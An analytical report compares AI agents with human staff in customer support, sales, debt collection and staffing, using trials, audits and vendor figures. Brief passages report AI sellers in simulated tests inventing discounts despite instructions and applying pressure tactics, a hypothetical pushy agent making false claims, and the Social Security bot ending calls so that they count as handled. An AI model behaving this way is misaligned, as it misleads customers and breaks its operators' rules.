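The best large trial comparing AI voices with people comes from recruitment. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a trial with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines. Of about 70,000 applicants, some spoke to a human recruiter, some to an AI voice agent that introduced itself as an AI, and some could choose between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Recruiters then reviewed every interview and decided whom to hire.

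| Result | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who got a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Interviews that covered the guide thoroughly | 39% | 42% |
| Applicants who reported gender discrimination | 5.98% | 3.30% |

Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to still be in it a month later. These results are stronger evidence than the increase in offers, which might only reflect recruiters scoring AI interviews more generously. A later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), reports that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. Applicants found the AI less natural but rated the two kinds of interview about equally overall, and 78% of those who had a choice picked the AI.

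About 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the system had technical trouble in 7% of cases. The AI group still had better results with those applicants included, which makes the finding more convincing. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cautions that the trial covers only one provider, one labour market and one kind of job. Jabarian also took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the study.

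This trial shows that an AI voice can match people at holding a structured conversation and collecting information, which on a support line includes taking a meter reading or the details of a fault. It is much weaker evidence about billing disputes, where the AI agent has to decide who is right and change a record. The AI interviewer did neither, and the applicants had more reason to be patient than a customer with a wrong bill because they wanted a job. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian likewise says that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best.

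### What Social Security's 40% means

The US Social Security Administration changed its phone line for everyone at once, so there is no comparison group. In April 2025 it introduced an AI phone bot on its national 800 number. The bot greets callers and answers 74 common questions. In June 2026 the agency reported that automated systems handled nearly 40% of calls (Social Security Administration, 2026). In October it reported 40% for the whole fiscal year (*Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026*, 2026).

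In the audit by the Social Security Administration's inspector general (SSA OIG), "handled" means that an automated service dealt with the call and the caller never reached an employee, so it measures containment rather than resolution. The audit shows where the line's 94 million calls went in the 2025 fiscal year.

| What happened to the call | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automation handled it | 35 million | 37% |
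| An employee handled it | 33 million | 35% |
| It ended before the caller got service | 23 million | 25% |
| The caller got a busy signal | 3 million | 3% |

Automation handled 37% of all calls, but just over half of the calls that got any service. Until April 2025 the agency counted every automated response as a separate call, so a caller who asked two questions could count twice, and it is unclear whether the yearly total still includes some of these duplicates. Automation handled 1.6 million calls in September 2025, far fewer than the year's monthly average of almost 2.9 million. From May to September, another 3.8 million callers hung up on the automated system without getting an answer or completing anything.

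Critics doubt that all the calls counted as handled were solved. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, made about 25 test calls, which it describes as unscientific. According to AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, the bot couldn't answer some basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. When a tester asked how to estimate a benefit, the bot referred them to the website and said that callers who had finished could hang up. Anyone who did so would apparently count as handled. A legal-aid lawyer in Philadelphia told AARP that the bot cuts off some clients once it classes their questions as answered, though she said it had improved dramatically since its launch. The agency replied that automation lets its staff concentrate on more complex needs and that it would keep refining the bot.

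The argument over waiting times is similar. The agency's published "average speed of answer" for the 2025 fiscal year was about 16 minutes, but callers who stayed on hold waited an average of 59 minutes, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. The published figure counts callers who immediately accept a callback as having waited zero minutes. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the agency's commissioner of lying about waits. The agency replied that the inspector general had found its figures accurate and its service improved. The figures are accurate for what they measure, but customers need a different figure to know how long they will wait.

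The agency also cannot credit the AI with all of the improvement. It had moved to a new phone system, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 to 7.5 minutes in July 2025, when local-office staff joined the line. A firm that introduces an AI agent, extra staff and a new phone system together will also struggle to tell which one helped.

### How to read a vendor's resolution rate

The same questions about what is counted apply to vendors' published rates. Suppose 1,000 customers contact the broadband company in a week. Its rules send 250 of them, such as those with a legal complaint, straight to staff. The AI agent tries to help the other 750 and closes 570 of those contacts without staff. Within a week, 90 of the 570 customers come back about the same problem. Another 50 get a wrong answer but don't come back.

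| Measure | Contacts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without staff, out of those the AI agent tried | 570 of 750 | 76% |
| Closed without staff, out of all contacts | 570 of 1,000 | 57% |
| Closed without staff, and the customer didn't return | 480 of 1,000 | 48% |
| Actually solved | 430 of 1,000 | 43% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the 76% even though the company's staff would still have to solve more than half of the customers' problems. To get from the first figure to the last, a buyer has to ask which contacts the vendor left out, whether a problem still counts as resolved if the customer makes contact again, and who decides that it was solved.

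When Salesforce announced in June 2026 that it would buy Fin (formerly Intercom), it said Fin's AI agent closes an average of 76% of support requests without a person. Aceverse's *76% in the Press Release, 51% Out of the Box* (2026), a blog post by a firm that builds AI support systems, puts the rate for a newly installed system at 51%. Both figures could be right, because firms improve their help pages and connect more of their records over time. A buyer should plan its first months around the lower figure.

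In *Autonomous AI agents in customer support*, Nesterenko (2026) found that some Salesforce pages claim the company's AI agent resolves more than 63% of conversations on its help site, while others claim 85%. Nesterenko, who works for a competing vendor, adds that the definitions of "resolved" differ or are missing. The article also quotes a rate of over 90% from ServiceNow, but that covers employees' requests to their IT departments, which are probably more uniform than complaints from the public.

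Some claims compare AI agents with staff on a measure that suits neither. An article in Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, gives voice AI agents a containment rate above 97% and calls this equal to the best staff, but the same containment rate doesn't mean the service is equally good. The rate also needs to be compared with the rate before the AI agent was introduced. T-Tech's scripted bot already closed 63% of conversations before the company had an AI agent, so a vendor that quoted only the 81% reached with the AI agent would take credit for many contacts that didn't need one.

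### Planning a trial on the billing line

The broadband company can avoid most of these problems by running its own trial. Its phone system should assign each customer at random to the AI agent or to staff when the call arrives, before anyone knows how difficult the problem is, and keep the customer in the same group if they ring again. Customers assigned to the AI agent should count in its results even if they refuse to talk to it or it hands them over to staff. Moving them to the staff's results would make the AI agent look better each time it handed over a call it could not resolve.

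The size of the trial depends on the non-inferiority margin. The company can use the same formula as for simulated calls, with the margin in place of the difference between the two error rates. If 20% of customers ring back whoever takes the call, and the company would accept a rate up to three percentage points higher for the AI agent, it needs about 2,800 calls on each side. With a margin of one point, it needs about 25,000 on each side. The phone system can count repeat contacts automatically, so even the larger trial is practical for a busy line.

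People have to check the calls for harmful errors. If staff make harmful errors on 5% of calls and the margin is two percentage points, scorers have to review almost 1,900 calls from each group. Where possible, scorers should not know which group a call came from. Scoring from transcripts with the names removed makes that easier, though some replies will still reveal that the agent is an AI.

The trial also has to last long enough for errors to surface. Alibaba's AI agent ran for 17 days, with a repeat-contact window of seven days. T-Tech's main trial ran for eight days, with a window of 48 hours. Neither window covers a monthly billing cycle, so the company should keep counting repeat contacts for at least five weeks after the last call in the trial.

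## Comparing AI with human sellers and debt collectors

Unlike a support customer, who has a problem to solve, a sales customer may not want anything, so a sales call can be free of errors and still sell nothing. Suppose the broadband company is promoting a faster package and assigns 1,000 similar customers each to its staff, an AI agent told to be cautious and an AI agent told to be pushy.

| Per 1,000 customers | Staff | Cautious AI agent | Pushy AI agent |
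|---|---|---|---|
| Calls with a false claim | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Sales | 50 | 15 | 70 |
| Sales cancelled within a month | 5 | 1 | 35 |
| Sales kept | 45 | 14 | 35 |

The cautious AI agent is the most accurate, the pushy one has the highest conversion (the share of customers who buy), and human staff make the most sales that last. The company should also track what customers do later, because someone who felt tricked may leave when the contract ends or ignore the company's next call. Few studies of AI sellers measure all of these outcomes.

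### What happens when the caller says it is an AI

The best-known comparison of AI and human sellers is *Machines vs. Humans*, a field experiment by Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019). More than 6,200 customers of a financial company got a highly structured phone call offering to renew a loan. The researchers randomly chose whether a person or a bot made the call, and whether the bot said it was a bot.

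Bots that did not disclose they were bots sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When the bot identified itself as a bot before the conversation, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers rated the disclosed bot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Luo and colleagues attribute these ratings to prejudice against machines, since the bot was just as competent.

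These bots predate the language models in today's AI agents, and a loan renewal is a short, simple sale to an existing customer. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well current agents sell. The disclosure effect matters more, because firms in the EU must now make sure customers know they are talking to an AI. Luo and colleagues found that disclosing later in the call did less harm, but late disclosure is hard to reconcile with that duty. They also found a smaller effect among customers who had used AI before. Many more people have used AI since 2019, so the effect has probably shrunk.

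A newer experiment found a much smaller effect. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) tested a voice bot that contacted 11,000 truck drivers for a Chinese freight platform. Disclosure reduced the drivers' response rate by about 11%. The effect on cold calls could be larger, because the drivers were being offered work, which they presumably wanted more than most people want a sales call.

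There is little agreement on how to soften the effect. *When sales agents aren't human* (2025), a policy brief from a Portuguese university, recommends disclosing at the start and giving the bot humour, emojis and a personal touch. That advice is mostly for typed chat, and the brief discusses whether people intend to buy, which is weaker evidence than whether they do. In *Justification for AI Use*, Grabe and Lübke (2025) registered a test of whether adding one sentence to explain why the firm uses AI keeps callers on the line during live service calls. The registration describes only the design, but a firm could easily copy it on sales calls.

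### Collecting debts in China

In debt collection, as in selling, the caller wants money and the other person can refuse. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a large Chinese online lender that used both staff and AI callers to chase late payments. The AI callers had obviously synthetic voices and followed a script. They sorted each borrower's reply into one of seven categories, such as agreeing to pay or claiming to have paid already, and answered accordingly.

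The first comparison relies on the lender's rules for assigning debts. AI callers permanently kept nearly all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of principal remaining, while staff took over larger ones by the sixth day. People who owe 299 yuan are much like people who owe 301, so a jump in repayments at the 300-yuan line shows the effect of leaving a debt with AI. This method, called a regression discontinuity, works well near the line but provides little evidence about large debts.

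The second comparison was a randomised experiment on larger debts. Each month the lender picked a random tenth of the newly overdue debts. AI callers handled half of these through the fifth day, and staff took over on the sixth. Staff handled the other half from the start.

Choi and colleagues measured the share of the overdue payment that the lender collected, counting later payments as worth slightly less. The table shows how many percentage points less the lender collected when it used AI.

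| Time since the payment was due | AI callers permanently (small debts) | AI callers until day 5, then staff (larger debts) |
|---|---|---|
| Day 2, when calls begin | 4 points | 9 points |
| Day 30 | 9 points | 0.8 points |
| One year | About 5 points | 0.7 points |

The first column understates the early gap, because AI callers also started on most of the debts just above the 300-yuan line. In the randomised experiment, the gap peaked at 12 percentage points on day 5, when staff had collected about half of the overdue money and AI callers about 38%. Staff cut it to 2 points by day 10. The last 0.8 points of the gap barely shrank over the next 11 months, although staff were by then calling both groups.

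The borrowers whom AI had called first were also more likely to miss each of their next 12 monthly payments. Among those who always dealt with staff, 60% missed the next payment, and the rate was 2.3 percentage points higher in the AI group. A trial that ended after a month, or counted only the original debt, would not have shown this.

A weak first call by a human did no such lasting harm. Borrowers whose first call came on a weekend, or from a caller with less than four months' experience, repaid 1 to 1.5 points less on the first day, but the difference soon disappeared. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that contact from an AI is especially damaging, but they accept that the evidence is only suggestive, because even those human calls worked much better than the AI's.

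### Why borrowers broke their promises to the AI

Part of the gap arose because the lender had staff call more often than AI. Staff rang each borrower 29% more often on the first day of calls. Until April 2022, they also rang borrowers' parents and colleagues more often in the first few days, which put extra pressure on borrowers. The lender then stopped all calls to parents and colleagues before day 5, but AI callers still collected 9.4 points less than staff through day 4.

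Choi and colleagues compared conversations using the first call that each borrower answered on the first day of calls. Borrowers were about as likely to hang up on an AI in the first ten seconds as on a person. But the AI's calls lasted 28 seconds on average, 31 seconds less than staff calls after adjusting for the time of day. About 44% of borrowers promised the AI that they would pay, 21 percentage points fewer than promised staff.

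Borrowers also kept fewer of the promises they made to AI. Those who had promised a person were 20 percentage points more likely to have paid by the end of the day, even though staff accepted promises to pay by the following day and the AI did not. The equivalent problem in sales is customers who agree on the phone but don't complete the purchase.

These AI callers date from about 2021 and 2022, and today's AI agents can hold much better conversations. A newer agent should do better if borrowers resisted because the AI was clumsy, but better conversation may not help much if they felt little obligation to a machine. The study can't separate the two explanations, since the short, uniform calls point to clumsiness and the broken promises point to a weaker sense of obligation. The lasting damage was no smaller with a better version of the AI, though all the versions were still quite limited.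 Choi and colleagues also raise the possibility that people will come to assume every caller is an AI, in which case staff could lose some of their advantage.

Testing an AI caller on its own can also overstate the benefit of an upgrade. The best upgrade raised collections by 3 points over the first five days, but the gain came mostly from people whom staff would have persuaded on day 6. After one day of staff calls, the advantage had fallen to 1.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. A firm that gives the easy leads to AI should measure total sales, or it will credit the AI with sales that staff would have made.

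### Whether the AI callers saved money

Choi and colleagues subtracted the callers' pay from the money collected. Each additional AI call cost almost nothing, while staff cost about 1.2 yuan in fixed pay per minute of calls in the early days, plus a commission of around 0.5% on what they collected.

For debts around 300 yuan, staff brought in more than AI even after subtracting their pay, but after about eight months the difference was no longer statistically significant. On larger debts, the lender lost money by starting with AI. Weighted by the amount overdue, the loss after a year was 0.39% of the overdue payment, or about 4 yuan ($0.55) on a payment of 1,000 yuan.

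That loss is small enough that the costs left out of the calculation could reverse it. Including the cost of recruiting, training and managing more than 2,000 callers would favor the AI. Including the cost of developing the AI, and the later payments that borrowers in the AI group were more likely to miss, would count against it. In a country with higher wages, the same AI callers might have paid for themselves. The study clearly shows that AI collected less, but it gives only weak evidence that AI was a bad investment.

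### Scripted calls and simulated customers

*Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (Kaewtawee, Modecrua and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer kind of telesales AI agent. The researchers' company, Amity, sampled about 1,000 recorded calls and wrote a playbook from the best ones, covering product facts, typical objections and ways to close a sale. The playbook became the instructions for a Google speech model, which generated the agent's speech.

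Human sellers and the AI agent then took calls from an actor who played one of three scripted roles: a cooperative customer, a sceptic who haggled over price, or a customer with a complaint. Seven evaluators scored the recordings on 22 criteria without being told which seller was the AI. The AI matched the human sellers at introducing itself and explaining the product. It did worse at handling objections, steering the call towards a sale and closing it, especially on the harder calls.

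The team found some simple causes. The instructions did not make clear that the goal was to book an appointment, and they stressed politeness so much that the AI agent let customers ramble. The agent also read out list markers from its instructions, such as "Point number two". After the team fixed these faults and trained the model on some well-handled objections, the agent's scores for handling objections and for sales drive rose by about 20%. It was still slightly worse than the human seller in the hardest scenario.

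The study is more useful for finding faults than for predicting sales. No one in the study was deciding whether to buy anything, and its three scripts cover few of the ways a call can go. A firm could use the study's scorecard to improve its AI agent before a live trial.

Larger tests use a language model instead of an actor to play the customer. In *Sell More, Play Less*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 15 models sell financial products and consumer goods by text in 1,805 scenarios. Scores are out of 10. Half of each score reflects how ready the simulated customer seemed to buy, and an AI judge awards the other half for selling skill. In Chinese, five models beat a group of human sellers, with the best two scoring 6.74 against the sellers' 6.33. The sellers had at least a year's experience, but Su and colleagues stress that they were typical rather than expert.

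The choice of simulated customer changes the result. The human sellers were tested only with GPT-4o as the customer, and it was fairly easy to persuade. Su and colleagues also trained a customer model on more than 8,000 sales conversations, and it took longer to persuade. The models ranked quite differently with the two customers, and the correlation between their scores was 0.57 in Chinese and only 0.24 in English. The claim that AI matches typical sellers is therefore based on tests with the more easily persuaded customer.

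The more realistic customer also showed that pushing too hard can backfire. In one follow-up conversation, the customer asked for time to think, and the AI seller replied with a limited-time discount, a claim about other buyers and a warning of scarcity. The customer then refused outright. GPT-4o tended to tolerate such pressure. Some of the AI sellers also invented discounts, despite explicit instructions to use only the product information.

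*SmartSalesBench* (2026) focuses on buyer resistance and covers 13,680 simulated sales conversations with four models. It can show which tactics a model lacks against a particular type of buyer. But the buyers and judges are small language models, and without human sellers for comparison, the benchmark can't show whether an AI agent could replace staff.

### Selling by chat in online shops

The best evidence that AI can match human sellers comes from typed chat. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analysed randomised experiments from 2023 and 2024 at a large cross-border shopping platform. The largest gain came from an AI chatbot that answered customers' questions before they bought. The comparison group got an automatic message that no customer service was available. Sales were 16.3% higher with the chatbot, and the share of customers who bought rose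 from about 6.0% to 7.3%. The average buyer spent about the same.

A firm thinking of replacing staff needs a different comparison. In further experiments, some customers dealt only with staff, and others could transfer from the chatbot to staff.

| Comparison | Change in sales |
|---|---|
| Chatbot against no service | +16.3% |
| Chatbot with staff behind it against no service | +25.0% |
| Chatbot against staff | +3.7% (not significant) |
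| Chatbot with staff behind it against staff | +11.5% (weak evidence) |

The 3.7% estimate leaves open whether the chatbot does better or worse than staff. Based on the published standard errors, the 95% range for the chatbot's sales runs from 6% below staff to 14% above. For the share of customers who bought, it runs from 8% below to 6% above. A firm that accepts a relative shortfall of 10% in that share could therefore call the chatbot good enough, but a firm with a limit of 7% could not.

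Customers who used the chatbot returned products about as often as those who got no service, and gave slightly better ratings. These estimates rest on few buyers, so returns could have risen by more than 10%. Fang and colleagues didn't have the chat transcripts, so they couldn't count false claims. Two of the researchers were consultants to the platform and a third worked for it.

### A worked non-inferiority test

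The most direct recent comparison is *Selling in the Wild*, by Tannenbaum (2026), whose company sells Javo, an AI agent for online shops. Javo is a language model with extra training on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Its trial ran on 100 websites from May to September 2026. Twenty already had human chat staff, and the trial randomly assigned their visitors to Javo, the staff, another AI agent or no chat. Javo's greeting identified it as an AI.

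Tannenbaum wanted to show that Javo was not much worse than staff, so the whole 95% range had to fall within a non-inferiority margin. The main outcome was the share of chat users who went on to buy, book or become a qualified lead (a likely customer worth following up). This share was 11.26% with Javo and 11.20% with staff. Javo's rate was 0.5% higher in relative terms, with a 95% range from 5.0% lower to 6.0% higher.

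| | Conversion |
|---|---|
| Staff | 11.20% |
| Javo | 11.26% |
| Worst end of Javo's range | 10.64% |
| Lowest acceptable rate with a 7% margin | 10.42% |
| Lowest acceptable rate with a 10% margin | 10.08% |

Javo passes with either margin. The table shows both because the paper sets the margin at 10% in its design but uses 7%, which is stricter, in its results. But a margin is only a safeguard if the researcher fixes it before seeing the data, and Javo would have passed with any margin above 5%.

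A conversation cost $0.06 with Javo and $3.40 with staff. A firm can choose the margin better by applying the break-even rule for sales calls to this $3.34 saving. If a sale earns $500, the saving makes up for a conversion rate 0.67 percentage points lower than that of staff, so Javo would need at least 10.53%, which it narrowly passes. If a sale earns $1,000, Javo would need 10.87%, and the trial can't show that it reaches that rate. So the same result could justify replacing chat staff who sell shampoo but not those who sell expensive furniture.

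### Reasons to doubt the Javo result

Tannenbaum, the paper's only author, is the founder and chief executive of the company that operates Javo. The paper states that it claims no study registration, independent statistical review or external ethics approval, although an appendix refers to a "Registered Plan". Outsiders therefore can't check that the margin and the other criteria were set before the results were known.

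The people who used the two kinds of chat may also have differed. Across all 100 sites, about 8.1% of visitors assigned to Javo sent a message, compared with 5.8% of those assigned to staff. Part of this gap is probably because some visitors in the staff group came outside working hours and saw only a message form. But Javo also opened with its own greeting, which may have drawn in different people. The fairer comparison covers every visitor assigned to each group, whether or not they used the chat. The paper includes this comparison in its plan but not in its reported results.

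Some of the other results are surprising. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no chat, and by 16.9% compared with an AI agent that had the same tools but ran on GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model. These figures imply that the GPT-5.2 agent earned about 6% less than no chat. That could happen if the agent annoyed customers, but the paper doesn't explain it. The 16.9% gain is also far above the 1% to 4% expected in the paper.

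The paper's safety results leave out comparisons that a firm replacing staff would need. Reviewers found an unsupported claim in 0.15% of Javo's messages and 0.56% of the GPT-5.2 agent's. They also reviewed conversations with staff, but the paper doesn't give the equivalent rate for staff. It compares returns and cancellations only with the group that had no chat, so a firm can't tell whether Javo's sales are returned or cancelled more often than sales made by staff.

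Tannenbaum also gave Javo the test by Su and colleagues, in English and with the tougher customer. Javo scored 7.01, human sellers with at least five years' experience scored 6.88, and those with one to three years scored 6.13. A version of Javo without training on what it must not say or offer scored slightly higher, at 7.13. A firm choosing by sales score alone would have picked that version, even though it completed only 58% of a set of shop-support tasks with strict policies, compared with 73% for the normal version.

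Fang and colleagues also found that AI chat sold about as well as staff, which makes Javo's result more believable. Together, the two studies make a fairly good case for AI in typed sales chat on shopping sites, but an independent trial with current models would be much stronger evidence.

### Cold calls remain untested

| Kind of selling | Closest comparison with people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Typed chat with shoppers on a website | Fang and colleagues; Tannenbaum | About equal |
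| Loan renewals by phone | Luo and colleagues | Equal if the bot hid what it was, far worse if it disclosed first |
| Debt collection by phone | Choi and colleagues | AI clearly worse, with callers from about 2021 |
| Booking a sales appointment by phone | Kaewtawee and colleagues | Close on easy scripted calls, worse on hard ones |
| Cold calls by voice with current models | None | Unknown |
| Large sales that take weeks and several contacts | None | Unknown |

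No large randomised trial appears to have compared a current voice AI agent with staff on cold calls. The successes in online chat are a poor guide, because those shoppers had chosen to send a message, whereas a cold call interrupts people and the caller has a few seconds to interest them. In the job interviews that Jabarian and Henkel studied, the AI voice agent did well largely because it collected information more consistently than many different recruiters. Consistency is useful for qualifying a lead, but it doesn't show that the AI could change a reluctant person's mind.

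An AI that converses may not even do better than a recorded message. *Monologue vs. Dialogue* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports a telemarketing experiment with 90,000 people in which a one-way message got an 18% higher response rate than an AI that could converse. The experiment used an older kind of AI and measured responses, so the result may not hold for current models or for sales. But a recorded message is cheap enough that a firm should include one in its own trial, if the people on its list have agreed to such calls.

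The broadband company could run that trial with customers who have consented. It should assign each customer to staff, the AI agent or the recording before anyone dials, and count the people who hang up as soon as they hear that the caller is an AI. It should score the calls for false claims and count sales only after the cancellation period has ended. It should then follow all the customers for a year, including those who didn't buy, to see who leaves or stops paying.

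The number of customers a trial needs depends on the profit from a sale. The following numbers are for a case where staff sell to 5% of leads and an AI call costs $3.60 less than a staff call. The margin comes from the break-even rule, and the sample sizes come from the formula used for the support trials.

| Profit per sale | Largest acceptable shortfall in conversion | Customers needed in each group |
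|---|---|---|
| $100 | 3.6 points | About 580 |
| $500 | 0.72 points | About 14,400 |
| $1,000 | 0.36 points | About 57,500 |

These numbers assume that the AI agent sells as well as staff. If it sells slightly worse, the test needs more customers. For a cheap add-on, the company could have its sales figures within days. For an expensive package, it may not have enough customers to run the test, so staff are the safer choice.

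## Deciding how many staff can go

Once an AI agent passes its trials, the broadband company still has to decide how many staff it needs. If the agent resolves half of all calls, the company can cut far fewer than half of its staff, because the calls the agent resolves are mostly short ones.

### From calls resolved to work removed

Suppose 1,000 customers ring. Half have easy questions that take staff 4 minutes each, and half have hard problems that take 10 minutes, so staff spend 7,000 minutes on the phone. An AI agent that takes over all the easy calls removes 2,000 minutes, or 29% of the work. If 100 of those customers ring back and staff spend 6 minutes on each, the saving falls to 1,400 minutes, or 20%.

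A firm can put its own figures into the same calculation:

share of work removed = (c·t − r·u) / T

Here c is the share of calls the AI agent finishes, t is the time staff would have spent on each of them, r is the share of all calls that come back to staff, u is the staff time each of those takes, and T is the average staff time per call before the AI agent was introduced. In the example, the formula gives (0.5 × 4 − 0.1 × 6) / 7, or 20%.

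The AI agent will usually also answer the hard calls before handing them over. Each row in the next table adds one more cost to the row above it.

| Situation | Staff minutes per 1,000 calls | Work removed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff take every call | 7,000 | – |
| The AI agent finishes all the easy calls | 5,000 | 29% |
| 100 of those customers ring back | 5,600 | 20% |
| Staff lose a minute on each hard call, catching up after the handover | 6,100 | 13% |
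| Staff need three more minutes of rest in every hour | 6,420 | 8% |

A good handover can reverse the effect shown in the fourth row. If the AI agent identifies the caller and passes on notes that save staff a minute on each hard call, it removes 27% of the work instead of 13%. The company might gain more from better handover notes than from a higher resolution rate.

T-Tech's trial, described earlier, shows a similar gap with real customers. The AI agent almost halved the share of conversations that reached staff, but staff time per customer fell by only 30%, presumably because the conversations that still reached staff were longer.

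The shares of enquiries that firms advertise are therefore a poor guide to staffing, because a firm could involve AI in every enquiry without cutting any jobs. Nicastro reports in *AI Will Eliminate Nearly Half of All Customer Service Jobs by 2030* that AI resolves 90% of enquiries from travellers at Heathrow Airport and is "involved in" 96% of customer enquiries at Anthropic, the AI company.

A firm also needs enough staff for its busiest hours. Suppose the company's busiest hour comes just after it sends out bills, when 60% of calls are hard. The AI agent then removes 15% of the work, compared with 20% on average. If the busiest hour instead comes during a network failure, when 80% of callers only want to know whether their line is down, the AI agent would remove 43% of the work. A firm should calculate the savings for its peak hours before calculating them for the year. It also needs a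 plan for when the AI agent breaks down, because staff scheduled for 5,600 minutes of calls would then face 7,000.

The AI agent also creates some work. Somebody has to check its calls, and scoring 100 a week is more than one full-time job. Somebody else has to keep its instructions up to date. If a company has 100 telephone staff and the AI agent removes 8% of their work, the company can do without eight of them but needs about two people for the new jobs, so it saves six. A company with 1,000 staff could do without 80 and might need few more than two for the new jobs, so large call centres have much more to gain.

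The extra rest in the last row of the table is a guess, because there is little evidence on how a day of only hard calls affects people. Alibaba's trial can't settle this, because its AI agent took only about 6% of chats and left staff plenty of easy ones. *Before you cut your contact center workforce for AI agents* (Rennyson, 2026) argues that the remaining calls will be more complex and more emotional, so firms will have to hire problem-solvers instead of people who can follow a script. Problem-solvers may cost more.

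### What service departments have done

Most firms have cut far fewer jobs than vendors' resolution rates would suggest. Gartner surveyed 275 customer service leaders in July and August 2026, and Gibson reported the results in November. Only 21% had reduced their staff because of AI, and those departments cut an average of 16.7% of their workforce over the previous 18 months. Averaged over all the departments, ignoring differences in size, that is a cut of about 3.5%.

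| What leaders reported | Share of the 275 |
|---|---|
| Moving staff to different roles within service | 71% |
| A hiring freeze | 45% |
| Moving staff to other parts of the business | 39% |
| Forced reductions | 20% |
| Already rehired people after an earlier cut | 7% |
| Planning to rehire within 18 months | 11% |

*AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 4% of service organisations had got the return they expected from AI. More than half of the organisations had hired specialists to support their AI projects.

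The share of departments with cuts has barely changed in a year. In October 2025, Gartner (2025) found that 20% of 321 leaders had reduced staff because of AI, while 55% were handling more customers with stable staffing. More cuts are planned. In April 2026, Gartner (2026) reported that 31% of leaders had made AI-driven layoffs of frontline staff or planned to make them by early 2027.

Another Gartner figure is harder to reconcile with these. IT-Online reports that 63% of service leaders are gradually reducing frontline staff by not replacing people who leave. Perhaps many leaders don't count unfilled vacancies as cuts, or had only begun reducing staff. A firm comparing itself with others should check whether a figure covers only dismissals or all lost jobs.

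The cuts are also unevenly spread. Rennyson cites SuccessKPI, a contact-centre software vendor, which analysed more than 400 contact-centre accounts and expected most of the coming year's reductions at a handful of very large consumer brands, in sectors such as telecoms, cable television and technology. Most mid-sized centres were stable or growing, and healthcare, delivery and government were adding staff. These are projections for one vendor's customers, but they fit the arithmetic above, in which a large centre spreads the cost of supervision over many more calls.

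### Forecasts of large losses and of rehiring

The best-known forecast of large job losses is *AI Will Reshape Customer Service Jobs In Dramatic Ways*, in which the research firm Forrester predicts that AI will eliminate 49% of current customer service jobs by 2030. Forrester modelled two-year and five-year scenarios from assumptions about staffing ratios and containment rates. It expects the largest reductions at centres with hundreds of thousands of enquiries a month.

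Gartner's survey gives a rough check on the 49%. If every service department in the world cut staff by 16.7% every 18 months, the rate among the 21% that made cuts, about 40% of jobs would be gone by the end of 2030. Forrester's forecast therefore requires nearly all firms to cut faster than the minority that have started. That could happen, since AI agents are improving quickly and the past 18 months may be a poor guide to the next four years. But a model based on containment rates will overstate the losses if it treats a contained call as an average call.

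Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* warns that estimates of job losses "are all over the place" and that many contact centres will not reach the projected rates of automation. They may lack the necessary records and system connections, or the consequences of a failure may be too serious. Forrester forecasts that the whole US economy will lose 6% of its jobs to AI by 2030, and its *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate* adds that firms that automate too much may face costly reversals.

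Gartner (2026) predicted in February that by 2027 half of the companies that blamed AI for staff cuts would rehire people to do similar work under different job titles. Its analyst Kathy Ross said that broader economic conditions, not automation alone, had influenced most of the recent cuts. Gartner had earlier forecast that half of the organisations expecting AI to shrink their service workforce significantly would drop those plans by 2027, and that no Fortune 500 company would have eliminated human customer service by 2028.

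The November survey gives the rehiring forecast some support. It found that 21% of firms had cut staff because of AI, 7% had rehired and 11% planned to rehire. If the firms that had rehired were all among those that cut because of AI, they would make up a third of that group. Adding the firms that planned to rehire would take the share well past half, although the two groups may overlap and some firms may have made their earlier cuts for other reasons. Rehiring can also mean bringing back only three people out of 300.

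In a newer forecast, which counts people instead of companies, Gartner (2026) predicted in October that by 2029 employers will rehire 30% of the employees they dismissed and replaced with AI, often at a higher cost, if they don't improve their workforce planning. The forecast covers all kinds of work, not only customer service. It also implies that 70% of those jobs would not come back, so it conflicts less with Forrester's forecast than it appears to. Many firms may rehire a few people while the total number of jobs still falls a great deal.

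### Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Salesforce

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total. The company said this was equal to the work of 700 full-time staff and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. By these figures, each of the 700 would have handled about 3,300 chats a month, or more than 150 every working day. Even allowing for chat staff serving several customers at once, the AI assistant seems to have taken mostly very short chats.

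In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting people again. By Klarna's own figures, its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff in November 2025, more than before the new recruitment. The cut seems to have lasted, with a small number of people added back for the customers who needed them, although many commentators had treated the recruitment as proof that the replacement had failed.

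In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing a voice bot that, it said, had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, arguing that call volumes were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank withdrew the cuts, apologised and admitted that its assessment had been inadequate.

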